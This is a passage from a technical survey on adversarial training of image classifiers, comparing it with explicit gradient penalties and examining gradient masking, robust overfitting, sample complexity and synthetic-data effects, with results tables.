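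*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) showed that standard training has the same limit problem with $\delta=0$. The preference for small weights therefore comes from gradient descent, which both methods use. Adversarial training changes the constraints that the small weights must satisfy. This favours the specification view, although Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformed Low-Rank Parameterization Can Help Robust Generalization for Tensor Neural Networks*, describe a related effect as regularization. They deduce that adversarial training can push the weights of very large tensor networks towards approximately low rank. For linear models, one can turn the robust constraint into an added norm, as in the example above, but Lyu and Zhu's theorem does not show how to do this for deep networks.

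Lyu and Zhu also prove that in deep linear networks on separable data, the product of the weight matrices converges to the max-margin direction of the *original* data. This is expected for $\ell_2$ attacks, which reduce every margin by the same $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ and so leave the best direction unchanged. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks the direction can change, as it did in the table. Adversarial training may still approach the max-margin direction much sooner than standard training. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) shows that for linear classifiers, standard gradient descent may need exponentially many steps to reach a large margin, while adversarial training needs only polynomially many. A penalty that described only the final classifier would not capture this speedup.

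The theorem leaves much unresolved about practical networks. When a weak attack generates the training examples, only the margins at those examples matter, so the limit may not be robust to a stronger attack. A stationary point of the margin problem may also be a poor solution. According to *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021), even standard training of two-layer ReLU networks can converge to points that are not local optima of that problem. Residual networks are generally not homogeneous, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) called their implicit bias poorly understood. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) has since extended the theory of standard training to some non-homogeneous networks.

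Training can also approach the limit slowly. For linear classifiers under $\ell_\infty$ attack, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* proves that the error in direction shrinks only as $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, and that this rate is the best possible in general. The ratio $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ is still 0.19 after a million steps. The same paper reports that when neural networks were trained normally, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights rose and then hovered around 2 divided by the step size, whereas under adversarial training it rose and then oscillated down to well below that level.

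## Replacing adversarial training with an explicit penalty: what the comparisons show

Researchers have compared explicit penalties with adversarial training since 2017. Early results favoured penalties largely because the attacks were weak, and some penalties lost almost all their apparent robustness once other researchers used stronger attacks. The best result so far on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is from a gradient-norm penalty that comes within five percentage points of adversarial training.

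### The first comparisons

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived double backpropagation as a defence. They penalized the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the input gradient in a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). They concluded that the penalty increases robustness "as much or more than adversarial training".

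That conclusion rests mainly on transferred attacks, where the attacker computes a perturbation on one network and applies it to another. Against transferred single-step perturbations, the penalized networks were the most accurate at large radii. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better at radii up to 0.3, the radius used in training. But an attacker with access to the network can compute perturbations from that network's gradients, and Ross and Doshi-Velez noted that their penalized networks seemed vulnerable to this. They had also chosen the penalty's strength based on the networks' accuracy against transferred attacks.

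The baseline was also weak because it trained on single-step attacks, which can lead to catastrophic overfitting. For their own multi-step attacks, Ross and Doshi-Velez asked 11 people to label the perturbed images instead of relying on accuracy, because the images had begun to resemble the class that the attack was aiming for. On MNIST, people labeled 16.4% of the images that fooled the penalized network as the target digit, compared with 2.0% of those that fooled an undefended network. This is a fair objection to counting errors at large radii, but it does not show how accurate the penalized networks were under a strong attack at a small radius.

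The penalized networks and the adversarially trained networks tended to misclassify different perturbed images, and using both methods together on SVHN gave the best protection against single-step attacks. The two methods were therefore probably not interchangeable in this setting, although strengthening either one alone might also have helped.

### How gradient masking creates false robustness

The same experiments included a clear case of gradient masking. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network outputs. On MNIST and notMNIST, the gradients of the distilled networks vanished, so the attack left the images unchanged. The networks appeared robust, but perturbations made for other networks fooled them easily.

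A gradient penalty can cause masking too. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derived a bound that separates real robustness from masking. Let $s(x)$ be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so that $s$ is negative when the network is right. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the most by which $s$ can exceed its linear approximation within a distance $\varepsilon$. No perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can cause an error if

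$$-s(x)\;\ge\;\varepsilon\,\|\nabla s(x)\|_*+\omega(\varepsilon).$$

A small gradient helps only if the other two terms don't offset it. For example, dividing all the scores by ten shrinks every term by the same factor and leaves the safe distance unchanged. The gradient can also be small at $x$ but large a short distance away, in which case $\omega$ is large and the bound guarantees nothing.

The second kind of masking is harder to detect because the gradients are not zero. They lead the attack to a local maximum of the loss where the prediction is still correct, even though the model misclassifies a higher maximum elsewhere in the ball. Starting the attack from many random points helps. Even if only one start in a thousand leads to an error, 10,000 starts will almost certainly find one.

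### Logit pairing as a warning

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed three penalties on a network's logits in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Two require no search for adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of two images without adversarial perturbations, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. Both add random noise to the training images. The third, adversarial logit pairing, penalizes the difference between the logits of an image and those of an adversarial version that PGD finds, so it still requires a search.

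Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained networks with all three and tested them against increasingly strong attacks in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 MNIST images at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3. The default attack takes 40 small steps, and the two stronger ones take 200 larger steps.

| Training | Clean | Default PGD | Stronger PGD, one start | Stronger PGD, 10,000 starts |
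|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8 | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 98.5 | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| Adversarial training | 98.9 | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |

Only the two methods that use a search kept most of their robustness; the other two lost nearly all of it. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, logit squeezing looked more robust than adversarial training under default PGD, a weak attack, with 27.0% accuracy compared with 16.0%. With 400 steps and 100 starts, the order reversed, and accuracy fell to 1.7% for logit squeezing and 6.7% for adversarial training.

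Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many local maxima in the networks trained with logit penalties. Local maxima can also cause attacks that never compute a gradient to fail. SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, left the logit-squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy when run from a single starting point. An unsuccessful gradient-free attack is therefore only weak evidence against gradient masking.

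The inventors of adversarial logit pairing reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against targeted attacks at 16/255, which each try to produce a particular wrong class, compared with 1.5% for adversarial training. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released network with up to 1,000 PGD steps and found an accuracy of 0.6%. Raising the number of steps in the original evaluation code from 20 to 100 was enough to lower accuracy substantially. The inventors accepted this result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased networks.

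Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that the method departs from the min-max problem by applying the classification loss to clean images and by using training perturbations that push towards a chosen wrong class instead of maximizing the loss. In tests by Mosbach and colleagues on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, adding the pairing term to full adversarial training contributed little to robustness. Accuracy under their strongest attack rose from 16.3% to 16.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 41.2% to 37.0%.

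### A penalty from finite differences

Finlay and Oberman took more care over attacks. They applied four attacks to each of 1,000 images and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. One attack uses no gradients, and another begins its search far from the original image. PGD was the most effective attack on most images, but one of the others did better on a significant share.

Their penalty is the squared dual norm of the input gradient. Double backpropagation was too slow for their larger networks, so they estimated the gradient's size from how much the loss changes over a short step. For the $\ell_2$ norm,

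$$\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_2^2\approx\Big(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\Big)^2,$$

where $d$ is the direction of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and $h=0.01$. Training then needs two ordinary backward passes. The estimate also contains a little of the curvature between $x$ and $x+hd$, which Finlay and Oberman considered an advantage, because the bound above requires the loss to be nearly linear as well as flat.

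The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for a ResNeXt-34, a convolutional network with ReLU units, converted from error rates to accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean | $\varepsilon=2/255$ | $\varepsilon=8/255$ | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ | 93.6 | 75.1 | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| Penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, radius 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
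| Adversarial, radius 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman called the penalty competitive and put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5%. At 8/255, however, the best adversarially trained network beats the best penalized one by 12.7 percentage points. The 5% figure matches the gap between the best penalized network and the network adversarially trained at 2/255. That 2/255 network was more accurate than both penalized networks in all three columns, so the penalty did not give a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy either, although it halved the training time.

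Under $\ell_2$ attacks, the more strongly penalized network did better than both adversarially trained ones. Fooling it took a perturbation of average length 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the network trained at 8/255. But the adversarial training had used $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and the penalized network's clean accuracy was only 79.7%.

On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 with the $\ell_2$ penalty in 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for standard training. They counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the five most likely. By this lenient measure, accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255 rose from 9.8% to 47.2%, but at 8/255 it was still only 4.1%. The experiment shows that a gradient penalty can work at this scale, but they had no time to train an adversarial baseline, so it doesn't show whether the penalty can replace adversarial training.

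### A gradient penalty on a vision transformer

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, supplied the missing comparison. Their network was Swin-B, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and repeatedly combines information from different patches. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet and continued for 100 epochs with the objective

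$$0.8\,\ell(x)+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1,$$

where $\varepsilon=4/255$ and $\sigma=0.225$ converts the radius to the scale of the network's inputs. The second term is the first-order penalty for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, computed by double backpropagation at unperturbed images only.

The baseline was adversarial training with three PGD steps at 4/255, using the leading ImageNet recipe at the time. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last three columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

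| Training | Clean | $\varepsilon=1/255$ | $\varepsilon=2/255$ | $\varepsilon=4/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

At 4/255, the penalized network has 92% of the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained one. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain this. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses only the network's outputs, and doubling the number of steps in its other attacks raised their success rate by just 0.02%. Perturbations made for the adversarially trained network also harmed the penalized network less than perturbations made for the penalized network itself, whereas the opposite happened with defensive distillation.

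Dividing the objective by 0.8 gives the ordinary loss plus 1.5 times the first-order penalty, which is the penalty the expansion prescribes for a radius of 6/255. The penalized network thus needed a larger nominal radius than the attack's 4/255, possibly because the linear approximation underestimates the damage at 4/255.

Increasing the penalty's weight to 1.4 and reducing the loss's to 0.6 raised robust accuracy to 52.48%, but clean accuracy fell to about 76.2%, a point below that of adversarial training. Interpolating between the two settings suggests a gap in robust accuracy of roughly four points at equal clean accuracy. This estimate is rough because the second network was the first one trained for 30 more epochs.

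A training step on one batch of images took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 2.94 seconds with adversarial training and 0.75 seconds with standard training. The penalty therefore took 63% as long as adversarial training. The three methods need five, eight and two forward and backward passes through the network, respectively. Single-step adversarial training would need only four, but when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried it on the same transformer, it suffered catastrophic overfitting. By epoch 57, the network had 52% accuracy under the single-step attack and 9.8% under 100-step PGD. Just before the collapse, it was 0.8 points less robust than the penalized network, which never collapsed. The penalty is therefore more stable than single-step training, although it needs one more pass per step.

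### Why smooth activations matter

Earlier gradient penalties had done much worse on large datasets, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this largely to the ReLU. Swin transformers use the GELU, a smooth function that resembles the ReLU but has no kink. To isolate the effect, they took a trained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GELUs or SiLUs (another smooth function), and trained each version for three epochs to let it recover. They gave a copy that kept its ReLUs the same extra training. They then trained every version for 50 epochs with each method. The table gives accuracy in percent, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

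| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Changing from ReLU to GELU raised the penalized network's robust accuracy by 23 points but the adversarially trained network's by only one point.

Their explanation concerns optimization. Gradient descent on the penalty requires the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the weights, and in a ReLU network the input gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. For example, a single unit with weight 1 and a pre-activation of 0.1 has a slope of 1. Lowering the bias by slightly more than 0.1 would turn the unit off and reduce the slope to zero, but the derivative of the slope with respect to the bias is zero, so gradient descent on the penalty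 leaves the bias unchanged. With a GELU, the slope at the same point is 0.58 and its derivative with respect to the bias is 0.79, so gradient descent lowers the bias.

The ReLU network was inaccurate on clean images as well as under attack, which supports this account because it suggests that training itself failed. If the penalty had merely made the gradients small at the training images and left them large nearby, the network would have been inaccurate only under attack. A ReLU network can still reduce the penalty by shrinking its weights, but this also weakens the signals used for classification.

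The experiment does not show that gradient penalties always fail with ReLUs. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks reached 91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a different form of penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the same penalty weight and recipe for every activation, and found that training was sensitive to the optimizer and initial learning rate. A weaker penalty might have suited the ReLU network better, though perhaps with less robustness.

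### What could account for the remaining gap

With smooth activations, a gap of between two and three points remained for the ResNet-50 and 4.5 points for the transformer. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list the cause of this gap among their open questions.

For the transformer, the accuracy gap was 0.42 points at a radius of 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. If the gap grew with the square of the radius, the first two values would be 0.28 and 1.14, given the gap at 4/255. The error of the first-order expansion grows this way when the curvature is steady, so the neglected curvature is a plausible cause. Measured curvature along the direction of attack also rose more in the penalized network than in the adversarially trained one, which is consistent with this explanation. But accuracy need not change in proportion to loss. The adversarially trained baseline was also trained at 4/255,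 and a network trained at a smaller radius might have had a larger advantage at 1/255 and 2/255.

If the penalty misses behavior away from the clean image, computing it at other inputs should help. Ten more epochs of training with the penalty computed at images with Gaussian noise raised robust accuracy only from 51.7% to 52.0%. Computing it at adversarially perturbed images gave 56.5%, slightly above adversarial training. However, that network started from the adversarially trained one and trained for only one more epoch, so it probably already had most of its robustness. This method also needs the inner search for adversarial perturbations, which the penalty at clean images avoids.

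### CIFAR-10 and the RobustBench leaderboard

At 8/255, the larger radius customary for CIFAR-10, the comparison is less favourable to penalties. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with their penalty and obtained 77.7% clean accuracy and 39.6% under AutoAttack. Their adversarially trained network had 69.8% and 42.1%, but this is a weak baseline. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under attack, lists a network of the same type from Wong and colleagues' work on single-step adversarial training with 83.3% clean accuracy and 43.2% under AutoAttack. That network beats the penalized one on both measures, though some of its advantage may come from better tuning, since the training recipes differ in other ways.

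The penalty of Roth and colleagues did match adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but apparently with a search of its own.

In early April 2026, the leading RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, all relied on the inner search of adversarial training. The top CIFAR-10 network had 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. It is a very large WideResNet, trained adversarially with 300 million additional synthetic images. The second entry modifies that network after training, and the next three are also adversarially trained. The CIFAR-100 leader had 42.7% robust accuracy and is adversarially trained, and the runner-up is a modified version of it.

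Penalties appear much further down the CIFAR-10 list of 99 entries. The local-linearity penalty of Qin and colleagues is 69th with 52.8% robust accuracy, ahead of the original network of Mądry and colleagues (44.0%), but it needs its own inner search. CURE, the curvature penalty, needs no such search and is 87th with 38.5%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack confirms that its robustness was mostly genuine. Two entries with regularization in their titles, *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* and *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, have 1.35% and 0.26%.

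The top networks on the leaderboard are larger and were trained on far more data than the penalty entries, which date from 2019 and 2020. A gradient penalty on a modern network trained with 300 million synthetic images might rank much higher. The rankings therefore show which approach has produced the most robust networks, but not how much of their advantage comes from the inner search.

### How far a penalty can replace the search

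The case for replacement is strongest at small radii. On ImageNet, the penalty came within about one point of adversarial training at 2/255 and below, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had earlier found a similar match on CIFAR-10 at roughly 1/255. At 4/255, someone who cares more about saving computation than about a few points of robustness could reasonably choose the penalty. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, even forms of adversarial training that need little computation give better results. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also attacked their ImageNet networks at radii up to 32/255 and found that the gap widened with the radius but stayed below ten points. Both networks had trained for 4/255, however, so this measures how well their robustness extends to larger attacks, not how a penalty designed for a larger radius would perform.

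The penalty nearly matches adversarial training on ImageNet, but this also depends on smooth activations, while adversarial training works almost as well with ReLUs. Scale is no longer an obvious obstacle, because the best result for a search-free penalty comes from a large dataset and a modern transformer. But that result covers one transformer at one training radius, and the gap between the two methods was wider there than for the smaller ResNet-50. A more decisive test would train models with both methods across a range of radii, tuning the penalty weight separately at each.

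## Overfitting and sample size: does adversarial training behave like a regularizer?

Adversarial training might limit model complexity as weight decay does, even if no explicit penalty reproduces it exactly. If so, a larger perturbation radius should narrow the gap between training and test performance, and long training should do little harm. Adversarial training should also help most when data are scarce, and its best strength should fall as the dataset grows. Deep networks only partly match these predictions, and their overfitting behavior is the opposite of what this view predicts.

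### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, a network can usually keep training long after it has fitted its data without losing test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter found that this isn't true of adversarial training in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training loss kept falling. They called this robust overfitting, which is distinct from the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training. The table gives robust test error in percent under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

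| Dataset | Radius | Lowest during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

With $\ell_2$ attacks the rise was between 1.2 and 5.7 points on the three smaller datasets and 31.8 points on ImageNet.

If adversarial training already limited complexity enough, further regularization would help little. Rice and colleagues tested several regularizers on CIFAR-10, tuning each one, with a smaller network, a pre-activation ResNet-18. Cutout blanks out a patch of each image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. In the last row, the training data also includes 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels predicted by an ordinary classifier.

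| Added to adversarial training | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| $\ell_1$ weight penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| $\ell_2$ weight penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Unlabelled images | 40.2 | 47.1 |

Early stopping selects the version of the network from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. No other method did better than this by the end of training, and weight penalties strong enough to remove the overfitting made the network underfit. Only combining early stopping with extra images clearly improved on early stopping alone.

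Excess capacity doesn't fully explain robust overfitting either. Rice and colleagues found that very wide networks had lower robust test error than narrower ones, but that error still rose late in training at every width they tried.

### A penalty can overfit too

Robust overfitting shows that adversarial training needs a separate regularizer. The adversarial loss could still contain a penalty, because a penalty that depends on the data can itself overfit.

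In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 100% of the training images correctly, with or without an attack. For the 0–1 loss, the robustness penalty (robust risk minus clean risk) was therefore zero on the training set, at least under the attack used. On test images, accuracy was 87.3% without an attack and 45.8% with one, a penalty of 41.5 percentage points.

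An input-gradient penalty can fall on training images while it rises on test images, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed. This cannot happen with a weight norm, because in a linear model the attack reduces the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ on every example, whether or not the model has trained on it.

Results for the same CIFAR-10 network also contradict the prediction about the gap between training and test accuracy on clean images. The gap was 4.8 points with ordinary training (100% training accuracy and 95.2% test accuracy) and 12.7 points with adversarial training.

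### Smaller gaps in loss, larger gaps in error

The most direct case for adversarial training as a regularizer is based on the gap between training and test loss. In *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and Jia (2020) trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet at increasing perturbation radii. As the radius grew, the gap between clean training loss and clean test loss shrank on all three datasets. But test error rose, and on CIFAR-10 the gap between training and test error widened.

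Their explanation is that adversarial training makes networks less confident. Margins on both training and test images cluster closer to zero, so more test images fall slightly on the wrong side of the boundary, but each mistake adds less to the loss. Two hypothetical classifiers with logistic loss illustrate this. Both classify all their training examples correctly, but the confident one has margins of 5 when right and −5 when wrong, while the cautious one has margins of 1 and −1.

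| Classifier | Test error | Training loss | Test loss | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 10% | 0.007 | 0.507 | 0.50 |
| Cautious | 15% | 0.313 | 0.463 | 0.15 |

The cautious classifier makes more mistakes but has the lower test loss and the smaller gap.

The gap in loss is therefore weak evidence of complexity control. Dividing the confident classifier's outputs by five reduces the gap from 0.50 to 0.10 without changing any of its decisions. A regularizer that only rescaled outputs would not make the model a simpler classifier.

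Wen and colleagues also found that, in most layers, the singular values of the weight matrix varied less after training at a large radius than at a small one, so those layers stretched changes in different directions more uniformly. They argue that this smooths out differences between classes along with adversarial noise, which would explain the loss of accuracy. The measurement fits this account but doesn't establish it, because the spread of the singular values doesn't determine their size. A matrix with singular values 10 and 10 has no spread, but it amplifies every perturbation more than one with singular values 3 and 1.

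Wen and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the generalization gap of a robust network. The bound suggests that larger margins reduce this gap, but the networks with the smallest gaps had the smallest margins. They acknowledge that the bound may be loose and use it mainly to choose what to measure.

### Robust accuracy takes more data

Robust overfitting may happen partly because robust classification is a harder statistical problem. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that it is harder in a simple model with two Gaussian classes.

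Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, and each coordinate equals the label ($+1$ or $-1$) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 3. A learner with one training example can multiply that input by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. On new examples the margin averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,000, so the classifier is almost never wrong. But the noise in the weights raises their $\ell_1$ norm to about 25,000. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\varepsilon=0.5$ lowers the margin by half of that, about 12,600, and nearly always succeeds. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights. The attack then lowers the margin by about 7,300 and nearly always fails.

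Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the dimension. One example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy, but robust accuracy at a fixed radius $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples. Up to a logarithmic factor, no learning algorithm can use fewer, so no choice of regularizer would remove the difference.

However, the need for extra data depends on the distribution. In their other model, every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of these values undoes any attack with $\varepsilon<1$ and needs only one example. Adding a similar thresholding layer reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has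 over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

### Why clean accuracy can fall in small samples

Robustness is a more demanding goal, but that alone does not explain why *clean* accuracy falls. Adversarial training gives the model extra information, namely that nearby inputs share a label. If they do, one would expect this information to improve clean accuracy.

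Raghunathan and colleagues constructed a regression problem in which adversarial training does harm. Almost all inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number. An ordinary smooth fit to a few examples is a straight line, which is right at every whole number. Adversarial training also requires the function to be flat around each training input, which forces it into a staircase. When the training set covers only a few of the steps, the fitted staircase predicts poorly elsewhere. The training problem is convex, so faulty optimization cannot be the cause.

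With more data, the disadvantage shrinks, and adversarial training eventually has the lower clean error because it also gets the rare inputs between whole numbers right. If the correct function is constant instead of a staircase, adversarial training has the lower error at every sample size. Adversarial training is therefore a helpful regularizer when the robust function is simple, but it raises clean error when that function is complex and there is little data.

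*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) traces the effect to the rule that selects among functions that fit the data. Suppose a linear model has true weights $(1,0)$ on two features that the training data don't cover. The minimum-norm fit sets both weights to 0. Adding a correctly labelled example with features $(1,1)$ requires only that the weights sum to 1, so the minimum-norm fit becomes $(0.5,0.5)$. If the features have variances 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to $0.25+2.5=2.75$. The new example narrows the set of possible functions, as a regularizer would, but the minimum-norm rule then selects a worse one.

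On CIFAR-10, both papers found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy less as the training set grew, and they predict that the loss will disappear with enough data. That is an extrapolation, and theory allows other outcomes. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that in some simple models, more data first widen the gap between robust and standard classifiers. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes a strong-adversary regime in which more data make the robust model worse, possibly after a short initial improvement. When the training set is very small, adversarial training can lower even *robust* accuracy, as *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) demonstrates with 20 or 50 examples and attacks aimed at the informative part of the input.

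Whether robustness must reduce accuracy depends on whether the permitted perturbations ever change the correct answer. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) proves that the conflict can be unavoidable in a simple setting. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) argues in response that the classes in real image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both robust and accurate. It attributes the tradeoff seen in practice to current training methods, and reports better generalization after adding dropout, which switches off random units during training. The improvement from a standard regularizer is further evidence that the robust objective does not regularize enough.

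### What extra and synthetic images changed

Extra data have since removed most robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, and the added images do not need human labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that unlabelled examples make up for the shortage of labelled ones in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model. They also used 500,000 unlabelled images to beat the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the time by more than five percentage points.

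The images need not be real either. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated images with a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained a WideResNet with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training whose loss is the clean loss plus a penalty on the largest change an attack can cause in the predictions. The table gives accuracy in percent under 40-step PGD at 8/255.

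| Generated images | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.66 | 46.47 |
| 50,000 | 56.96 | 50.02 |
| 200,000 | 61.69 | 60.32 |
| 500,000 | 63.85 | 63.69 |
| 50 million | 65.35 | 65.23 |

The number of training steps was the same in every row. Training six times as long improved robust accuracy further with 20 million generated images, but only led to more overfitting without them.

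Wang and colleagues call the cause of robust overfitting "still debated", but their results strongly support the view that the training set is too small for the robust task. With more data, the network fit its training images less well and its test images better, as expected if it had been memorizing. But the extra data came from a generator trained only on the original photographs, so part of the problem must lie in how adversarial training uses a small dataset, not just in how much information the dataset contains.

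Ordinary regularizers become less useful as the training set grows. In the same study, none of five more elaborate data augmentations beat simple cropping and flipping once the network had a million generated images to train on. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that generated data nearly closed the gap between training and test accuracy in certified training, and that removing dropout then improved the results. The radius stayed the same in these experiments.

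More recent work mostly tries to get more out of synthetic data. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), methods designed to prevent robust overfitting improve robustness but reduce clean accuracy when combined with synthetic images. The paper reports improving both by also training the classifier on a diffusion model's internal representations. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites scaling studies that found limits to adding data. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 leveled off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people, and adding synthetic images helped less when their quality was poor.

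### A fixed radius and a tuned penalty weight

Adversarial training's effect persists however much data the model sees, but this doesn't rule out its being a form of regularization. The effect of a penalty with a fixed coefficient also persists, even in a linear model.

In a regression with one standard Gaussian input, a true weight of 1, and target noise of variance 1, adversarial training and ridge regression can shrink the weight equally even with unlimited data. The formula given earlier for Gaussian data has its minimum at a weight of about 0.92 when $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ridge regression gives the same weight when $\lambda=0.09$. Bias therefore does not distinguish the two methods.

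In adversarial training, the threat determines the radius $\varepsilon$, whereas the user of a regularizer tunes the penalty coefficient to the sample. For ridge regression with $n$ examples, the coefficient that gives the most accurate learned weight in this problem is $1/n$. A coefficient of 0.09 is therefore about right for 11 examples but far too large for 1,000, where the best value is 0.001. The radius does not depend on the sample size. If an attacker can change the input by 0.1, a learned weight of 0.92 has the lowest worst-case loss, and having more data is no reason to move it towards 1.

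The staircase experiments used both a radius and a penalty weight in the same objective. Raghunathan and colleagues retuned the coefficient of a smoothness penalty at each sample size but kept the set of perturbations fixed. Adversarial training is a regularizer in the full sense when the radius is chosen to improve generalization, as in the kernel method whose feature radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

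### Perturbations that raise clean accuracy

Several methods use adversarial perturbations as a regularizer. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues developed, penalizes the largest change that a small perturbation can cause in the model's own predictions. This penalty needs no labels, so the method can also learn from unlabelled data. On MNIST with all the labels, it lowered the test error of a fully connected network from 1.11% to 0.64%.

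AdvProp, a 2019 method, trains an image classifier on both clean and adversarial images but normalizes their activations separately, so that the unusual statistics of adversarial images do not affect how the network processes clean ones. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, by 0.7 percentage points. SMART, a method for fine-tuning language models, perturbs the vectors that represent words and penalizes the resulting change in the output. It improved the accuracy of BERT, an early language model, by about one point on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another.

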